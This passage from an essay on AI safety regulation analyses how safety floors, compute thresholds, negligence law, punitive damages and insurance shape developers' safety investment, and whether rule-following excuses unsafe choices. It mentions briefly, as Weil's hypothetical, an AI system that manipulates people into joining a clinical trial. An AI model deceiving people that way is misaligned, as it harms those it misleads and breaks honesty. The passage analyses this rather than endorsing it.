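3. The upstream firm brings the model to a safety level *u*, or withdraws.
4. The downstream firm raises safety to a final level *s*, which cannot be lower than *u*, or withdraws.
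5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

Revenue is *r* × *s*, so customers pay more for a safer product. The upstream firm receives a share *δ* of it. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further improvement more expensive than the last. With *a* and *b* as the two firms' cost factors, their profits are

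upstream: *δrs* − *au*²

downstream: (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *b*(*s* − *u*)².

The units of safety are arbitrary. Harm to outsiders appears in neither formula, so each firm cares about safety only because customers pay for it or a regulator requires it.

The simplest case sets *r*, *a* and *b* to 1 and splits revenue equally. Without regulation, the downstream firm gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Adding *x* costs it *x*², so it stops at *x* = 0.25, where the cost of a little more safety equals the revenue from it. It adds this amount regardless of the upstream firm's level. The upstream firm faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns ½ × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

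Now the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49 from the downstream firm, which is less than the market already delivers. This floor lets the upstream firm cut its investment to zero, because the downstream firm must then reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching it costs the downstream firm 0.49², or 0.2401, against revenue of 0.245, so staying earns it a profit of 0.0049, slightly better than leaving. The upstream firm collects 0.245 and spends nothing, so it earns more than its earlier 0.1875, while final safety falls to 0.49.

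Without the floor, the same cut would have hurt the upstream firm. The downstream firm would still have added only 0.25, final safety would have dropped to 0.25, and the upstream firm would have earned 0.125.

The following table uses the same formulas, with an equal split throughout.

| Safety floor | Upstream firm invests | Final safety | Upstream firm earns | Downstream firm earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
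| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Downstream 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Downstream 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Upstream 0.5 and downstream 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.49 lowers safety by only 2%, and its larger effect is on who does the work. A floor just above 0.375 lowers safety the most, by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the upstream firm's half of the revenue would be worth less than 0.1875 and the firm therefore carries on as before.

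A strict floor on the downstream firm doesn't backfire. When the floor is 1, the upstream firm has to contribute 0.293. Otherwise the downstream firm would lose money and withdraw, leaving both with nothing. Safety doubles, but the downstream firm makes no profit, so in practice it might well leave. In this example, no product is viable if the downstream floor is above 2.

### How general the backfiring is

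Laufer and colleagues prove that the example generalizes to every game of this form in which the firms invest only in safety, costs are quadratic and each firm gets some share of the revenue. Every such game has a downstream floor that is below the level of safety the market would reach on its own and that makes the product less safe.

The proof compares the upstream firm's options before and after the floor is introduced. Under a weak floor, the firm can still follow its old plan. It can also choose a plan that leads the downstream firm to exceed the floor, but those plans were available before, and it preferred the old one. The upstream firm would therefore switch only to a plan under which the downstream firm just meets the floor. Among those plans, it prefers the one that requires the least investment, just enough to keep the downstream firm in business.

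Suppose the regulator sets the floor slightly below the unregulated level, by an amount *ε*. In the example, the upstream firm loses ½*ε* of revenue by switching to the cheap plan but saves its whole investment cost of 0.0625. The saving doesn't depend on *ε*, so the switch is always worthwhile if the floor is close enough to the unregulated level. In this example, any *ε* below 0.125 is small enough, which gives the limit of 0.375.

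The range of harmful floors is widest when the upstream firm, which builds the model, takes most of the revenue, and it narrows as that share falls. With a share of 20%, the firm would invest only 0.1 without regulation and could save only 0.01 by stopping, so only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would backfire.

The fall to zero upstream investment depends on an equal revenue split that the firms cannot renegotiate. In their appendix, Laufer and colleagues let the firms learn about the floor and then choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. With a floor of 0.49, the upstream firm takes 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. It invests 0.245, almost as much as without regulation, and earns 0.36995, while the downstream firm earns nothing. Final safety is again 0.49, so the floor still backfires.

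In the version for a 2025 conference, Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second quality firms can invest in. They prove that some weak downstream safety floor reduces safety, provided that the cost of improving both qualities together doesn't lead a firm to choose only one. If customers paid only for performance, the market would produce no safety, so a floor could not reduce it. They also simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits, and found that floors could backfire under all three bargaining rules they tried.

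Floors on both firms can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, which is more than either earns without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome through a voluntary agreement. If the upstream firm invested 0.5 as agreed, the downstream firm would do best to add only 0.25, earning 0.3125 and leaving the upstream firm with 0.125. The upstream firm can foresee this, so it would not invest 0.5. Binding floors prevent the downstream firm from underinvesting, so Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers might rationally ask for regulation.

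Suppose the upstream firm in the 0.49 case later tells a court that the rule made its cut rational. That is true on the model's assumptions, but the firm was under no pressure to cut. If it had kept investing 0.25, it would have earned 0.1875, as it did before the floor. By cutting, it gained an extra 0.0575 at its partner's expense. The downstream firm has a much better complaint, because it nearly doubled its safety work, from 0.25 to 0.49, and still sold a less safe product. A regulator that put the floor in the wrong place may deserve some blame too, but the upstream firm still profited from a cut it didn't have to make.

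Actual rules rarely match the theoretical model this neatly. The EU Act places duties both upstream, on developers of general-purpose models, and downstream, on makers of high-risk systems, but the developers' duties do not set a measured level of safety that their models must reach. A sector rule that sets such a level for a medical device, but does not cover the AI model inside it, would be closer to the case that Laufer and colleagues worry about.

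### A model in which floors do not reduce investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result. In its example, competing travel agencies buy access to one language model for their customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the loss, not the model's provider. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. The agencies then negotiate their access fees, add their own safety training, and compete for customers.

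In this model, a minimum safety level for the agencies' chatbots never reduces the provider's investment or total investment. A minimum below the level the agencies would choose anyway changes nothing. A higher one raises total safety to at least that minimum, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model doesn't reduce total investment either. Tsoy warns that in both cases a very strict minimum could drive firms out of the market, as it can in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

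He says the difference arises because they assume quadratic costs and don't model downstream competition or bargaining directly. Bargaining alone can't fully explain it, since Laufer and colleagues found backfiring under three bargaining rules. The shape of the costs and the timing of the bargain seem to matter more.

In Tsoy's model, an agency pays the same price for each additional unit of safety training, and each unit prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the agency aims for a fixed total. Suppose that total is 50 units, measured by their effect on the agency's chatbot. If the provider supplies 20, the agency adds 30, and if the provider supplies none, the agency adds 50. A floor of 49 gives the provider no new opportunity to supply less, because the agency would have filled the gap without it. In the other model, the downstream firm adds the same amount however much the provider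 supplies. The total therefore falls when the provider supplies less, and only a floor can make the firm fill the gap.

Tsoy's provider keeps investing even when a floor guarantees the final result because it negotiates fees after its own safety training, when each agency can see how much work the provider has saved it. Part of that saving goes to the provider as a higher fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares before either invests. The upstream firm receives only a share of revenue, so it gains nothing from lowering its partner's costs unless the partner would otherwise withdraw.

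A provider in Tsoy's model can still invest too little in upstream safety. The agencies together would sometimes be willing to pay for more of it, since one improvement to the shared model helps all of them, but separate fee negotiations don't give the provider the full value of that improvement. Underinvestment can therefore occur without regulation, so a developer can't always blame a rule when its product turns out to be unsafe.

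Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its predictions on data from AI companies. Tsoy assumes identical agencies and perfect enforcement, and he leaves out catastrophic risks, so his reassuring result may not apply to the dangers SB 53 addresses. Laufer and colleagues prove that harmful floors exist but do not show how much damage they would usually do, and they leave competition among downstream firms for later work. They also assume that the downstream firm cannot make the model less safe, although they cite research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

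Which model fits better depends largely on how downstream firms respond to a less safe AI model. If the makers of hospital tools do more safety work until they reach their usual standard, a weak floor should do little harm. If they run the same fixed set of checks on whatever AI model arrives, the upstream firm can exploit a floor. A regulator could find out by comparing what these firms spent on safety before and after they changed suppliers.

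## Liability rules that make a negligent choice pay

The prospect of paying damages should make a developer careful even where no threshold or release rule applies. But carelessness is sometimes still cheaper for the developer, even though a court would find the developer at fault.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

In the United States, someone hurt by an AI model would usually sue its developer for negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the victim must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. She must show that each of these is more likely true than not. A developer that followed industry standards can still lose, because the whole industry may be too careless.

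Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke away from its pier in New York harbour and sank. If a precaution costs *B*, and would remove a probability *P* of a loss *L*, then omitting it is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Here *L* is the victims' loss, not the developer's expected loss, as in the hospital example. Juries seldom do the calculation, but it expresses the comparison used earlier to distinguish a reasonable choice from a merely rational one.

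Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury pays for it, even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, which courts treat as abnormally dangerous. Courts can also add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to punish and deter, normally only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly.

### A harm larger than the firm

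Suppose a precaution costs a lab $50 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of the precaution, so omitting it is negligent under Hand's formula. But the lab has only $20 billion, and victims can't collect more than that, so its expected liability is $20 million. The lab therefore saves $50 million by skipping the precaution and takes on only $20 million in expected liability.

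Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a firm can pay at most *A*, it gains by skipping a precaution that the formula requires whenever

*P* × *A* < *B* < *P* × *L*.

The lab in the example would need more than $50 billion in assets before liability alone made the precaution worth buying. This calculation leaves out the lab's other reasons for care, such as keeping its customers and staff. It also assumes that victims always win in court. If they won half the time, the expected liability would be only $10 million.

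The limit on what a firm can pay also removes its financial reason to make a disaster smaller. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $200 billion to $25 billion would save the victims $175 million on average and save the lab nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

The lab can truthfully say that skipping the precaution was rational. But a court would order the lab to pay because it should have taken the precaution, so the lab was at fault under the same rule that made its choice profitable. Negligence law also did not make the safer course more expensive, as a compute threshold can. The precaution costs $50 million with or without liability, and repealing negligence law would only reduce the lab's expected liability to zero.

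The lab has a better case against limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. If shareholders had to pay the other $180 billion, and were able to, they would want the lab to take the precaution. Legislatures accept some uncompensated harm to make it easier to raise money for risky businesses. They may therefore share the blame, but that doesn't mean they judged this particular risk acceptable.

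Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies skip precautions for this reason, but there is better evidence from industrial pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. An earlier summary (Akey and Appel, 2019) reported that the effect came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress. Financially healthy companies may have too much to lose to cut back on precautions.

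Firms can also move a liability to someone who can't pay it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of wells in four US states from 1992 to 2023. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had not been sold. Wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to have been sealed. Some sales had an innocent purpose, since small firms can often run old wells more cheaply. An AI company could similarly put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with little money, although no public evidence shows that one has done so.

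A firm that has already caused a disaster may become even more reckless. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls this gambling for resurrection. A lab with $20 billion that has done $30 billion in damage will go bankrupt once its victims win in court. A hurried release that might earn $15 billion could save it, and if the release goes wrong, the lab's owners lose little they would otherwise have kept.

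These arguments apply only to very large harms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful deaths and mental distress. A large developer can probably pay for harms on that scale, so it could not use the judgment-proof problem to explain why it neglected them.

### Tests that can become evidence

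A lab may also reduce its expected liability by knowing less about its risks. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that negligence law can discourage developers from investigating or documenting risks, because the records might later help a plaintiff.

Suppose a lab thinks its new model has a 50% chance of being flawed. A flawed model has a 1-in-100 chance of doing $2 billion in harm, so its expected harm is $20 million. Testing costs $1 million and a repair costs $15 million. On average, testing the model and repairing it if necessary would cost $8.5 million and prevent $10 million in harm, so the lab should test.

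If the lab doesn't test, there will be no record that it knew of the flaw. If victims then have a 30% chance of proving negligence, the lab's expected liability is $3 million (30% of $10 million), and it saves $5.5 million by staying ignorant. Staying ignorant would stop being profitable if courts readily treated a missing test as negligence. On these figures, the lab would test once the victims' chance of winning without a record rose above 85%.

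Ignorance is not a complete defence today either. Choi expects courts to judge AI developers by what a reasonably prudent developer would know, including commonly used techniques. A lab that skipped a standard test would struggle to show that it had been prudent, but one that never looked for an unfamiliar danger might be safer from liability. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

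The chemical industry shows how little testing companies may do when nobody requires it. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that 43% of the roughly 3,000 chemicals produced or imported in the largest volumes had no publicly available results on basic toxicity, and only 7% had a full set. Lin, in *Deciphering the chemical soup* (2010), calls the failure to test a "rational response" to markets, liability rules and regulation. He uses this to argue for compelling companies to test, not for excusing them. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, adds that environmental laws often fail to require research into possible harm and impose further regulation on companies that do it. The gaps in testing fit the theory, but they can't show how much of the ignorance came from fear of lawsuits, since testing also costs money.

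Even the allegations against AI developers mostly concern a different motive. According to Ramakrishnan, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week so it could release the model a day before Google's Gemini. If so, the company was responding to a competitor rather than to the rules of evidence.

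A legislature could reduce the reward for ignorance by requiring tests, or by letting developers use a record of careful testing to show that they were not negligent. Ramakrishnan would impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for the harm they caused or didn't hire independent evaluators. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation could make development safer and cheaper. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for them to remain ignorant of those risks.

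### Proving which precaution would have worked

A victim who can prove negligence must also prove that it caused her injury. Suppose a $10 million filter would stop 40% of the attacks that criminals carry out with a lab's model. The attacks do $100 million in expected harm, so the filter would prevent $40 million of harm, and omitting it is negligent. But each victim must show that the filter would probably have stopped the attack on her. If nothing distinguishes the attacks from one another, the chance is only 40% for each victim, so they all lose and the lab pays nothing.

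If the filter stopped 60% of attacks, every victim would win in court. The rule therefore encourages a developer to buy precautions that clearly work and neglect those that would help less than half the time, even when they are well worth their cost.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that courts usually judge care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to ask whether an AI developer used established safety methods, not whether it should have built such a model at all. If so, a lab gains more from another round of standard tests than from delaying release while researchers look for a better method. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic and thinks many plaintiffs could prove carelessness with enough time and effort.

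No study seems to have tested whether AI developers choose precautions in this way. In medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in US states that reduced doctors' liability, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had evidently been ordering some care because it protected them in court. The study shows that liability can lead to more effort on precautions of little use, but not that useful precautions get less effort as a result.

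Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A victim could then win without an expert witness on the lab's safety procedures, but would still have to prove causation. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, goes further. The original developer would have to pay if an AI system did something that would be a legal wrong for a human, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The victim would not have to identify a missing precaution.

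### Shields for certified firms

Some proposals protect a developer from lawsuits if it meets a standard or obtains a certificate. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this protection reduces the incentive to exceed the standard and could keep safety practices from changing while people in the field are still learning.

Certificates of unequal quality make this worse. Suppose one costs $30 million and prevents $100 million in expected harm, while another costs $5 million and prevents $10 million. A solvent lab facing full liability would do the work required for the first. If either certificate fully protects the lab from liability, it saves $25 million by choosing the cheaper one. The rule then rewards the less safe choice, and the lab can point out that the legislature accepted that certificate as sufficient. An audit under California's SB 813 offers a weaker reward because it will not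 be conclusive in court.

There is no comparable record of AI firms shopping for certificates. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, however, used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories polluted less. A legislature that wants to offer a shield could copy this arrangement.

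### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. In his example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a clinical trial, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company could compensate those people, but the same tendency to deceive in a more capable system might cause a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. The court would therefore add damages for that larger risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

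In the central example, the lab could not pay $180 billion of the possible harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge the lab $180 million for each near miss. This would raise its expected liability from $20 million to $200 million, making the $50 million precaution worth buying if it also prevented the near misses. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge for each must be $18 billion, almost everything the lab owns. With five, the charge would be $36 billion, which the lab could not pay, so the scheme would no longer work. Weil accepts this limit and says that approval before release may be necessary if warning signs are rare.

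A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and replies that courts should give heavy weight to how strongly the small harm correlates with catastrophic risk, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. This is sensible in principle, but courts would need a reliable estimate of that correlation, which nobody can yet provide.

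The US Constitution may also be an obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $2 million in damage, a $180 million punitive award would be 90 times the compensation. Courts can take some account of harm that nearly happened, but they might be reluctant to accept an estimate based mostly on what a future system could do. Weil's scheme remains a proposal, and the AI laws described earlier don't include it.

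### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure against harm too large for them to pay for on their own. With full cover in the central example, an insurer would expect to pay $200 million if the lab skipped the precaution and nothing if the lab took it. If the insurer could check whether the lab had taken the precaution, it would offer a discount worth far more than the precaution's $50 million cost. But the cover must be large enough. If the lab's own money and its insurance totaled $40 billion, the precaution would reduce the expected payout by only $40 million, and the lab would still gain by skipping it.

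Texas tried something similar with oil and gas drillers. A 2001 law made them buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers, which could already pay for most damage, didn't change. Some small firms cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. *Risky business* draws on *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), which found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. A similar rule for AI might push out small developers, including careful ones that couldn't afford the premiums.

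Financial guarantees do little when governments set them too low. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*, from the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense, cites a federal finding that deposits held against clean-up costs on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019. The estimated cost of restoring a site was $71,000.

AI would also be harder to insure than oil wells. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually insist on a cap, that they may be worse at monitoring their customers than people assume, and that nobody can say how large the worst AI losses would be. The US has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it caps their liability. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but much less sense for deterring catastrophe. He was still developing the idea in February 2026, and the announcement of his talk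 at Harvard College (2026) described insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, and a developer could not defend itself by pointing to its standard precautions. But the developer still could not pay more than it has, and when a disaster could bankrupt it, strict liability can even weaken the incentive for care. Suppose the $200 billion disaster has a 3 in 1,000 chance of happening, and the $50 million precaution reduces that to 1 in 1,000. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the lab's expected payment from $60 million to $20 million. That saves the lab $40 million, less than the precaution costs, so the lab skips it. Under negligence, a lab that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so it would save the whole $60 million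 and buy the precaution. This assumes that courts judge care correctly. They often won't, and Ramakrishnan thinks the problem remains severe under negligence too.

He also objects that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm their models do, even though they can't collect the benefits that go to others. A free model for finding software flaws might prevent $300 million in damage and help criminals cause $100 million. If the developer earned $20 million from the model and had to pay for the $100 million, it would withhold the model even though it does more good than harm. Weil answers that developers and their customers will accept full liability whenever AI's benefits exceed its risks. His answer holds for benefits that customers pay for, but not for a free model that protects people who never use it.

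Strict liability is easier to defend when the victims are strangers to the developer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for many products because customers can buy elsewhere, which often gives firms a market reason to protect them. They contrast this with liability to strangers. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients can't switch to a safer developer.

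American courts seem unlikely to make the change themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan adds that a leading summary of US law doesn't class activities in common use as abnormally dangerous, and that AI models with dangerous abilities may soon be common. From December 2026, a new EU product-liability directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial software, including AI. Claimants have to show that the product was defective, but they don't have to show that its maker was careless. They still depend on the maker being able to pay.

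## Whether following the rules makes an unsafe choice permissible

A lab that negligently skips a precaution because it could never pay for the disaster has broken a legal duty, so it can't claim that it followed the rules. A lab that stops just short of a compute threshold may have obeyed every rule that applied to it. If it offers this as a justification, it has to defend an argument like this one:

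1. The rules settle how much risk developers may impose on other people for the sake of AI's benefits.
2. The developer stayed within the rules.
3. A firm that stays within the rules may pursue its own aims.
4. So the developer did nothing wrong.

The rules include the law of negligence, so the second premise is false if the developer was negligent. To test the rest of the argument, suppose that no court would hold the developer liable.

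### The case for relying on the rules

People disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for better medicines or cheaper software. A legislature can hear from hospitals, researchers and developers before deciding, and voters can replace its members, whereas a lab's managers answer mainly to its investors. When California's legislature set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, it accepted that developers below that line would publish less. A developer may think it should respect this decision even if it would have drawn the line elsewhere.

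The best-known case for the third premise comes from the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) argues that executives are employees of a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. An executive who pursues a wider social aim at the company's expense is spending other people's money. In effect, he taxes them and decides how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. One of Friedman's examples is a company that cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than its own interests justify. He wrote that campaigners who demand this have failed to persuade most of their fellow citizens and are trying to get their way undemocratically. By the same reasoning, a lab that pays for more safety training than the law or its own interests require is taxing its shareholders to benefit other people.

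In 1968, Albert Carr compared business with poker in the *Harvard Business Review*. Poker players bluff, and nobody calls them dishonest for it. According to *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* (Kirkpatrick, 2002), Carr concluded that business has the ethics of a game, that the law sets its rules, and that an executive who never bluffs wastes opportunities the rules permit. A lab could likewise describe stopping at 99% of a regulatory threshold as skillful play within the rules.

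Developers can also appeal to fairness. Suppose five labs stop just below a threshold and each saves $5 million. A sixth lab could say that these rivals have no right to complain if it does the same. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, considers fair play the most promising basis for permitting tactics that would otherwise be wrong. The principle is that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share. Philosophers normally use it to establish obligations, but Applbaum asks whether it can also create a permission.

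### People who never joined the game

The poker comparison and the fairness argument apply only among those who chose to take part. Everyone at a poker table chose to play, and the five labs chose to compete. The patients in the hospital example made no such choice, so a lab can wrong them even if it is fair to its rivals.

Even willing players consent to less than Carr supposed. Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) quotes Applbaum's example of a used-car buyer who fully expects the dealer to deceive her about defects. Her expectation doesn't entitle the dealer to do it. *Of Dice and Men* adds that Carr switches between discussing games in general and poker in particular, although only some games involve bluffing. Koehn's *Business and Game-Playing* (1997) rejects Carr's analogy between business and games altogether. Kirkpatrick objects that a card player wins by outsmarting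 an opponent, while a business makes money by supplying what its customers want. He regards regulation as an infringement of entrepreneurs' rights, but he too denies that whatever is legal is moral.

Friedman's argument is harder to dismiss than Carr's because his rules were broader. They included "ethical custom" as well as law, and he required firms to compete "without deception or fraud". To establish the second premise, a developer that relies on him must therefore show that it kept to ordinary standards of decency as well as the law. Customs specific to AI are still forming, but knowingly endangering strangers to save a small sum falls below the standards of most trades.

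Friedman's comparison with taxation also assumes that the shareholders are entitled to the money. On the figures given earlier, the hospital lab saves $6 million by skipping the training round, or $4 million after its own expected losses, while outsiders face $40 million in expected harm. Skipping the round is therefore closer to taxing people who had no vote than paying for it would be. Most of his examples, such as holding down prices to fight inflation, concern executives who give money to a good cause. His pollution example is weak because it treats a duty not to endanger people as if it were charity.

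The argument also depends on what the owners want. Friedman accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, so the companies' managers can hardly argue that the owners hired them only to make money.

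### The letter of a rule and its purpose

A firm can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose, which the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls creative compliance. Her main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Some of its executives committed fraud, but much of its misleading accounting used legal devices. Her *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?* (2006) suggests that prosecutors may have missed an opportunity by not challenging creative compliance directly, although the scandal led others to question whether the practice was legitimate.

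Heath gives another example from Enron, whose traders exploited loopholes in California's electricity market. An internal review of one strategy, exporting power from the state, found no problem except the risk of bad publicity, because the exports may have helped cause an emergency there the day before. Heath compares this with athletes who use asthma inhalers to improve their performance. Sports officials don't ban the inhalers because they can't reliably tell who has asthma, but a healthy athlete who uses one still defeats the purpose of anti-doping rules. Heath concludes that firms should not game the rules, even where the wording lets them.

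California's threshold exempts smaller models because they are usually less dangerous. If a lab doesn't fix a model's tendency to help attackers because doing so would put the model over the threshold, the lab is using an exemption meant for safer models to release a more dangerous one.

The developer may reply that using an exemption isn't wrong. Someone who works fewer hours to stay in a lower tax band isn't cheating. This is a good reply when the public loses only some paperwork. A lab that ends the training of an already safe model slightly early, to avoid sending quarterly reports to the state, has done little or no wrong. The reply fails when the lab qualifies for the exemption by making other people less safe, because the lab then does wrong mainly by endangering them and only partly by evading the rule.

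A law's purpose can also be unclear. One legislator may have wanted a high threshold to protect small companies, and another to keep investment in the state. A practical test is to ask what legislators would have done if they had foreseen the conduct. They would probably have welcomed a cheaper way to train the same model, but few of them would likely have voted to protect a lab's decision to drop its refusal training.

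### How a firm loses its licence to compete

Heath's broader theory explains why people accept conduct in business that they would condemn elsewhere. If one petrol station cuts its prices, the station across the street has to follow, and both make less money. But drivers pay less, and everyone can tell from market prices how scarce fuel is. We therefore don't expect the first owner to ask how he would feel if a rival did the same to him. It is permissible for him to hurt his rival because this kind of competition benefits everyone else.

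Some tactics win sales without producing that benefit. In 1994, Hungarian paprika makers improved the colour of their product by mixing in ground-up old paint, much of which contained lead. Customers couldn't see the difference, honest producers came under pressure to do the same, and the country suffered an epidemic of lead poisoning.

Economists have proved that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But the proof requires conditions that no real market meets, such as buyers knowing what they are buying and no costs falling on outsiders. The law corrects some of these market failures but is too imprecise to correct them all, and Heath holds that firms must not exploit the ones that remain. In his view, managers needn't aim at the public good and may seek profit by lowering their real costs,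 but not by shifting those costs to other people. He thinks managers are usually best placed to know which they are doing.

By this standard, the hospital lab acted wrongly, because it avoided its own costs by knowingly leaving strangers with a much larger risk. If its managers had honestly and carefully concluded that the training was useless, they would have misjudged the risk, but not exploited a known defect in the rules.

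Heath's rule against gaming regulation applies to the lab's conduct even if the legislature, rather than the market, caused the problem. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* proposes amending Heath's account for a related case, in which companies seek income through political favours and the public loses. It treats the result as a government failure. The sudden jump in duties at a threshold looks like a government failure too, which matters for deciding who else is to blame. But the danger to patients is an ordinary externality, and it would exist without any threshold.

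Other critics mostly think Heath asks too little of firms. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that his approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) accepts that satisfying consumers is good but finds his business ethics too narrow. A review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he doesn't base his rules on rights or fairness. These criticisms don't help the developer, but they do suggest that Heath's theory misses part of what is wrong in the hospital case, since a patient would object that the lab endangered her to save money, whatever the effect on efficiency.

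### Whether a role can create a permission

Applbaum starts from objections like hers. He argues that institutions, and the roles they create, ordinarily can't make otherwise wrong acts permissible. He imagines a country called Roland, where nobody lies or pollutes for personal gain. Instead, each person appoints someone else as a trustee, and the trustees manipulate people and dispose of poisons on their clients' behalf. The people of Roland are proud of their loyalty, but they do the same harm as selfish people would.

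This undermines Friedman's argument that an executive is only the owners' agent. If a shareholder couldn't rightly endanger patients to gain $4 million, hiring a manager to do it wouldn't make it right. The managers also can't excuse the choice by describing it only as keeping compute within the applicable limit. They left the model able to help criminals break into a hospital's network, and the patients can judge them for that.

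Applbaum also points out that an act can be wrong to do even if it isn't wrong to allow. A legislature may decide not to regulate smaller labs because inspections are expensive, officials make mistakes, or it wants new companies to enter the market. These are good reasons for a legislature to leave a safeguard optional, but they give a lab no reason to skip it. The first premise therefore fails unless the legislature has decided that the risk itself is acceptable, and not just that the state shouldn't forbid it.

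Applbaum's argument fits some AI cases better than others. He writes mainly about people who deceive, coerce or use violence, while the hospital lab created a risk that a gang then exploited. Every useful model carries some risk, so imposing risk can't always be wrong. Applbaum asks whether the people who bear a burden could reasonably accept the reasons for it. Patients who benefit from AI might accept the risk that remains after sensible precautions. They would have no such reason to accept $40 million in expected harm so that a lab could save $6 million. Applbaum concedes that his objections lose much of their force if morality is only a matter of adding up benefits and burdens, but on these figures the lab's choice would be wrong on that view too, because the expected harm exceeds the savings.

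### What Friedman and the contractarians can reply

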